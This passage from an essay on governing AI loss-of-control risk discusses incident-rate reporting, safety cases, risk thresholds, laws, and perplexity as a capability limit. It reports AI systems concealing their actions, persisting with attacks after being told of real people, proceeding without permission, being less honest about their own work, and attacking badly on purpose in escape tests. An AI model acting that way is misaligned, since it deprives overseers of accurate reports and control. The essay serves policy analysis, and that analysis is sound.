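I think the first view is right about failures that come from carelessness or excessive persistence, which seem to make up most of the record so far. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was very hard to turn away from its attack, even after the company told it that it was dealing with real people. Counting milder cases of agents refusing to stop would measure the same tendency. The second view is stronger for systems that hide what they do. Incident counts are therefore likely to be most informative about present systems, and could become less so as models get better at concealment.

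### Reporting rules for a usable rate

Calculating a rate of misbehaviour requires an agreed definition of what to count. On 16 October 2026, three American agencies (NIST, the NSA and CISA) published voluntary practices that define a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, without an operator or an attacker having directed it. Eurasia Review's article on incidents without a hacker proposes a common record for such events and for near misses, stating the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how people contained it and what followed. A shared reference number on every report would help analysts avoid counting the same episode twice.

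Companies would then have to report how much work their agents did. Hours of agent activity may be a better unit than tasks, because a task can take a minute or several days. Injury rates use hours worked in the same way. Companies should report separate figures for each level of access. Suppose a company has 100 incidents in a million tasks that change live systems, a rate of 1 in 10,000. If it adds nine million requests to summarise documents, with no incidents, the combined rate falls to 1 in 100,000, although the tasks that change live systems are no safer.

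Reporting would have to be compulsory, or the most open companies would look the worst. California's Senate Bill 53 already requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control, as Stix and colleagues note, and the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days. The Observatory also wants companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). But a rate would need to include minor incidents too, to have enough events to show a trend. The International Atomic Energy Agency has made the same case for reactors, where thousands of low-level events are never reported outside the company that runs the plant.

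Outside reviewers could check the reports by reading a random sample of agents' records. If they read 30,000 records and found no violations, they could be about 95% confident that the rate of visible violations was below 1 in 10,000. This would require more access than outsiders usually get. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and search training data to learn how often similar incidents happened there.

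Random samples still miss whatever the records don't show, so the rules should also require tests of detection. A company could plant known violations among its agents' work and publish the share that its monitors caught. If the monitors caught 90 out of 100 one year and 60 the next, a one-third fall in reported incidents would not be evidence that the agents were behaving better.

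## Governing loss of control without a summary metric

AI companies decide every few weeks whether to continue a training run or release a model, and they can't wait for a reliable measure of the risk. For now they rely on written arguments and verbal ratings, while governments mostly regulate the procedure.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Companies in aviation and nuclear power already write them, and Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, argue that AI developers could use them too, to inform their own decisions and to satisfy regulators. A safety case about loss of control might claim that a model lacks the skill to escape, that monitors would catch it if it tried, and that operators could shut it down even if the monitors failed. Critics can challenge each claim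 separately. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, re-examine AI safety cases in light of how older industries use them.

In 2024 Anthropic sketched safety cases for an imaginary model whose developers could not rule out that it could cause a catastrophe, or that it could hide its abilities and undermine monitoring. Ideally, a complete safety case would support an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, but nobody can yet calculate that limit.

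OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, is more modest. It proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation will be hard.

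Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The standard is a list of good practices, such as tamper-proof records and repeated attempts to break out of the test environment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds at which such recognition blocks a run. The guidelines do not cover deployment.

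The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. As with the mark on the town's bridge, nobody has to debate the danger first, but OpenAI decides which alerts are high priority and how long staff have to respond.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from there to release. An internal advisory group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. The advisory group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, so they ultimately decide what is sufficient.

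The process can still lead a developer to withhold a model, even when doing so is expensive. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September after internal tests. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Mowshowitz quotes the company's head of safety systems, who told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects: it was less honest about its own actions, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI could see that the model was worse than its predecessor without an absolute measure of risk. But a developer relying on the same comparison would approve a model that behaved slightly better than a predecessor that was already too dangerous.

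### Ratings in words

Anthropic has summarised its own assessments in words, as "very low" in July 2026 and "low" in September. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes how a team reached a rating of this kind. The team defended a few dozen small claims about the model's alignment and its monitoring. It then wrote a couple of pages on each of nine pathways to harm, arguing that its risk was low.

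Outsiders can check the reasoning, but they can't tell how large the resulting risk is. A change from "very low" to "low" could mean that the risk has doubled or that it has grown a hundredfold. Sherman Kent of the CIA found the same ambiguity in intelligence estimates in 1951. Colleagues who had all approved the phrase "serious possibility" for a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia had meant anything from a 20% to an 80% chance.

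Verbal risk ratings also can't be added together. If "low" means a 0.1% chance for each of nine independent pathways, the total risk is about 0.9%. If it means 1%, the total is nearly 9%, which few people would call low. A company can avoid part of this problem by defining each rating as a probability range, but it then has to defend the ranges.

### What the laws require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to write their own criteria for accepting a risk. Loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory must assess. For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers, mainly by what the model can do, although it may add estimates of risk. If the company finds a risk unacceptable, it must reduce the risk before going ahead, and it may have to restrict or withdraw a model already on the market. The company makes this judgment first and reports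 to the European Commission, which can fine companies for breaking the underlying law. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's Senate Bill 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than \$1 billion in damage. It includes cases where a model evades its developer's control. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek up to \$1 million for each violation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, uses one process for both the Californian and the European rules.

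The Californian law defines severity precisely but describes likelihood only with the vague phrase "foreseeable and material" risk. One company might accept a 1 in 100 chance of such an incident and another a 1 in 100,000 chance, and both might describe their frameworks in the same words.

Requirements for outside audits, such as those in Illinois's Senate Bill 315, should expose developers that ignore their own procedures. But an auditor can much more easily establish whether a company ran the tests it promised than whether those tests were enough. AI auditors have few standards for loss of control comparable to the detailed accounting standards that financial auditors apply.

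### Risk thresholds

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a severe risk intolerable. They could define these by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk or in other ways. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, make the case for stating the acceptable risk directly, as regulators in several other industries do:

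| Activity | Harm | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
|---|---|---|---|
| American aviation | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour | None given |
| British nuclear plants | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year | 1 in 1 million per plant-year |
| British transport of dangerous substances | Accident that kills 1,000 people | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1 million a year |
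| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | Accident that kills 1,000 people | 1 in 1 billion a year | 1 in 100 billion a year |

A risk threshold refers to the harm itself, so a company can't satisfy it by doing well on an irrelevant test. It also lets a company compare different dangers in the same units. Without that comparison, the company might unknowingly accept a far higher chance of disaster from an autonomous model than from one that helps hackers. If the company sets the threshold in advance, it can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. And because the threshold doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, developers have a reason to invent better ones.

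Koessler and colleagues think the main objection is that the estimates are unreliable. They therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, which companies can test for more reliably. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable, then models how its systems could cause harm, and then works out the capability level at which the risk would be too high without further safeguards.

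Suppose a developer will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious loss of control each year. With ordinary safeguards, its risk model estimates the annual risk at 1 in 100,000 for systems that can do tasks that take a person a day, and 1 in 2,000 for systems that can do tasks that take a month. The capability threshold should then lie between a day and a month, and a system at the upper end needs safeguards that cut the risk at least fivefold. If all the estimates are ten times too low, even a system that can do only day-long tasks is at the limit. Errors in the risk model carry over to the threshold, but other people can see what the threshold is meant to achieve and argue about the right figure.

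For the same reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. An estimate above the threshold might oblige the company to tell its board or the regulator, or to let outsiders run more tests. Koessler and colleagues would give thresholds a larger role if the estimates became more reliable. Murray and colleagues' caution about their own figures shows that estimates are not yet reliable enough even for cyber attacks, where there is far more data.

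Better estimates would not settle how many kinds of risk a single threshold should cover. American launch regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of explosive debris, toxic gas and blast, then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. An AI company that chose its own categories could divide loss of control into ten scenarios, keep each just under a limit, and accept almost ten times the total risk that the same limit would allow if it covered all ten together.

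The baseline is also open to dispute. For cyber attacks, it makes sense to count only the risk that AI adds. Without AI there would be no risk of losing control of it, but a company could still argue that its own models add little to the risk its competitors' models will create anyway. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

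Better estimates also cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. The Swiss limits in the table are 100,000 times stricter than the British ones for the same number of deaths, though the activities differ. Maritime regulators have tried to derive a limit from benefits, measured by company revenue, but revenue would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery made with AI. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable. Companies currently make that decision implicitly whenever they release a model.

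### What the missing number costs

Without an agreed limit, a company can comply with its own rules while taking more risk than other companies. OpenAI's "sufficiently minimized" and Anthropic's "low" might describe the same level of risk or very different levels, and a regulator can't compare them as a bank supervisor can compare two banks' backtests.

States know that a tonne of CO2 saved in one country is worth a tonne saved in another, but AI companies have no such unit for sharing out the effort to reduce loss-of-control risk. After OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic hold back its next Opus and Mythos-level models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released another major upgrade or someone else caught up. This is a sensible gesture of goodwill, but it trades one model release for another, and one cancelled release might remove far more danger than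 another. With more than two companies, the bargaining would quickly become difficult.

There is no shared record of progress. OpenAI reports that its new requirements slow down releases and give it greater confidence. That may well be true, but outsiders can't tell whether its models are twice as safe as before the Hugging Face attack, or whether its safeguards have only kept up with the models' new abilities.

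Finally, without a summary metric, there is no trigger that doesn't depend on the developer's judgement. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold to "establish more evidence of alignment", as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The company didn't say how much evidence would be enough, which left it free to be cautious but would also have let it resume early.

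Anthropic's earlier commitment had a similar weakness. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A numerical limit would not have prevented this, since xAI had one for dishonesty and abandoned it. But xAI's limit was 50% on a named test, so anyone can see what it gave up. The protection Anthropic's pledge offered is much harder to assess, because Anthropic judged for itself which safeguards were adequate.

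Calls to slow AI development have the same gap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators working inside companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. None of these steps shows how much slowing would be enough. Suppose companies agreed to let the time horizon double every 14 months instead of every seven. Whether that was enough would depend on how fast safeguards improved, and there is no common measure of that.

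### Regimes that managed without one

Before the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, American regulators licensed plants against a "design basis accident". Regulators chose a severe failure, typically a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe while another safety component was also out of action, and the owner had to show that the plant would survive it. This did not require knowing how often large pipes break. Engineers could calculate the pressures and temperatures, and they added margins where they were unsure. The weakness was the choice of accident, because a plant that could survive a huge leak might still be damaged by a small one, as Three Mile Island was.

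AI companies could write a similar list. They might have to show that they could contain a model after a monitor had failed unnoticed, or after the model had copied itself to another computer. Companies can rehearse such events, but they have nothing like the engineers' physics to show that safeguards that held against today's model will hold against a more capable one.

Nuclear security is a closer parallel, since it deals with opponents who plan. The NRC describes a "design basis threat", the kind of attackers a plant must be able to repel, including their weapons and any help from employees. The NRC does not estimate how often such people will attack. A mock force attacks each plant at least once every three years, and the NRC requires improvements if the guards fail.

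OpenAI already does something similar by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, break through security boundaries and contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. The company doesn't have to know whether a model would try to escape, because it tests what would happen if one did. But OpenAI plans the attacks and judges the results itself, whereas at nuclear power stations the NRC, not the plant's owner, designs the attack scenarios and evaluates the guards. The NRC can also rely on the mock attackers to try their best, while a model that was hiding its abilities might attack badly on purpose.

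Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes use four biosafety levels, each with its own equipment and working practices. The American guidelines assign microbes to levels according to how easily they spread, how ill they make people and whether a treatment exists. The guidelines give no probability of escape, but inspectors can check equipment such as air filters without knowing the chance of an escape or an epidemic. The levels don't prevent every accident. In 2004, researchers in Beijing caught SARS after handling virus that colleagues had wrongly believed was dead, and one person outside the laboratory died.

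*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would copy this approach. It describes AI as having "no common measuring stick" and proposes that federal agencies publish hazard levels within six months, each with its own required safeguards. The levels would cover loss of control as well as cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction, and the agencies would test them against real incidents. Independent examiners would work inside the AI companies.

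This looks feasible, but microbiologists usually know more about what they are handling than AI developers do. A virus has a history of infecting people, and its properties change slowly, whereas developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Laboratories handle an unfamiliar microbe at a higher containment level until they know more about it. The equivalent for AI would be to train every new frontier model under the strictest conditions and relax them afterwards. OpenAI has moved some way in this direction by deciding to train its frontier models with no live internet access.

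All three regimes also have a public body that writes the standard. Public standard-setting for AI is weak outside the EU, and even in the EU companies draft their own acceptance criteria. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, which could give them common rules, but they would be writing those rules for themselves.

### Precaution

One response is to stop AI development until someone can put an upper limit on the risk of losing control. This approach puts the burden of proof on the developer. It is most persuasive when the loss of control would be permanent, because there would be no chance to learn from the mistake.

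It is hard to decide what would count as proof. Showing from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that a catastrophe has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year would take about 30,000 years without one, so the proof would have to come from argument. The developer of a weak model can argue that it isn't able to escape. Once a model is capable enough to escape, the developer has to show instead that its goals or its safeguards are reliable. No one yet knows how to measure that reliability, so a strict rule would in practice allow weak models and ban strong ones indefinitely.

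Some supporters of precaution would welcome that result, but the companies would not. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman on 30 November 2026, calls it imperative to continue building smarter AI. It also argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but gives no figure. The disagreement is partly about the harm a delay would do, including by postponing medical research, so it would remain even if both sides accepted that the risk can't be bounded.

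Short pauses are easier to justify because each is meant for a specific task. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August while it strengthened and attacked its research systems. The company could tell when that work was finished without knowing the probability of disaster.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor reject expert probabilities of extinction as a guide to policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they favour resilience, recommending measures that reduce society's vulnerability and its uncertainty about AI, such as better defences against cyber attacks, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. These measures are useful whether or not a catastrophe is likely, so people who disagree about the odds can support them.

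Organisations can also measure their resilience. A company can time how long it takes to stop all its agents, and a hospital can practise working for a day without AI. If the company needs two hours to stop agents that could do serious damage in 20 minutes, it can work on the problem and then time itself again. Such drills are also one of the few approaches that suit a gradual loss of control, because they show whether people could still take back the decisions they have handed over.

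Someone still has to decide how much to spend on resilience. Hospitals might easily justify a yearly drill, but keeping enough staff to replace every AI system would be very expensive, and whether it was worth the money would depend on how likely the emergency was. Resilience also helps only if people survive the first failure and can recover from it. It is a good response to wiped databases and major cyber attacks, but it can't reverse a loss of control that is permanent by definition.

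### A provisional number

A third response is to adopt a rough measure now and improve it through use. Reactor engineers did this with probabilistic risk assessment, which became official NRC policy 20 years after the much-criticised study of 1975. Koessler and colleagues likewise encourage AI companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds before the estimates are good.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a candidate. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text it hasn't seen. The log-perplexity is the average, over all the tokens, of:

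−ln(probability the model gave to the correct token)

Lower scores are better. On OpenAI's main dataset, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and OpenAI's recent models score below 0.8. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%. Models progressed from fluent conversation to advanced mathematics and hacking over that apparently small range.

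Pachocki wants developers to agree not to pass certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people's ability to monitor and understand AI reaches a stated milestone. These limits would be real triggers, and a company could watch a model approach them during training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of the measures. He quotes a METR employee who isn't sure perplexity is the right measure for pacing development but prefers it to training compute, because much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently.

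The perplexity score has serious weaknesses, and Pachocki admits several of them in remarks reproduced in Mint's *Explained*. Companies use different datasets, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and as models approach it, smaller improvements in score will correspond to larger jumps in ability. Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model gains by reasoning step by step, so a developer could stop just short of a limit and make the model much more capable by other means. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. It would be hard to derive a limit from past scores since, he says, it wasn't clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score.

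Perplexity is another measure of capability, so it can't show whether safeguards are improving. Companies could use it to learn more about how capability grows, and perhaps how to compare their models, but it alone would not show how capability relates to loss of control. The older metrics improved because people corrected them against observations, using temperature measurements for the carbon budget, daily losses for VaR and near misses for core damage frequency. A provisional number for loss of control would need similar evidence to correct it, which is a good reason to collect incident rates and the results of mock escapes alongside it.

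### No number at all

The opposite view is that a bad number would do more harm than none, because companies would game it. Koessler and colleagues take this concern seriously because a company facing a risk threshold has an incentive to produce low estimates, and the method is uncertain enough for it to do so while appearing rigorous. They suggest using outside assessors and dividing the work so that, for example, one person estimates the chance of acquiring a biological weapon and another estimates the chance of releasing it. That makes it harder for any one assessor to aim for a particular overall estimate.

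Companies can also game verbal ratings, and are less likely to be caught. When JPMorgan halved its VaR, investigators could compare the old and new figures for the same portfolio. If a company quietly started using the word "low" more loosely, outsiders would have no figures to compare. The danger of gaming is therefore a better argument against letting a weak estimate determine whether a model is released than against publishing the estimate. Critics can correct a published estimate if its assumptions are attached, and a company gains less by distorting it if a low figure doesn't automatically permit a release.

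### An early stage or a different kind of risk

The history of reactor safety suggests patience. After first estimating how bad an accident could be, the US Atomic Energy Commission licensed reactors for 17 years without a credible estimate of how likely one was. Governments have paid serious attention to loss of control over AI for a much shorter time.

Regulators could close several of the present gaps by requiring the incident reports and detection tests needed to estimate a usable rate of misbehaviour. There is no obvious reason why analysts couldn't eventually produce something like a core damage frequency for failures caused by carelessness, bad instructions or excessive permissions, at least for accidents of moderate size.

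More data would help much less with a model that deliberately evades control, because its behaviour would depend on what it knew about the safeguards and the tests. For the same nuclear power station, the NRC uses a calculated frequency for accidents but a design basis threat for attacks, which means assuming a capable attacker and testing the guards. It still does this after decades of experience with probabilities, and despite good reasons to want one for sabotage, so the lack of a number for deliberate threats is not a sign of immaturity. AI risk would be unusual mainly in that the attacker may be the product itself, and that each new version may be more capable than the one the defenders practised against.
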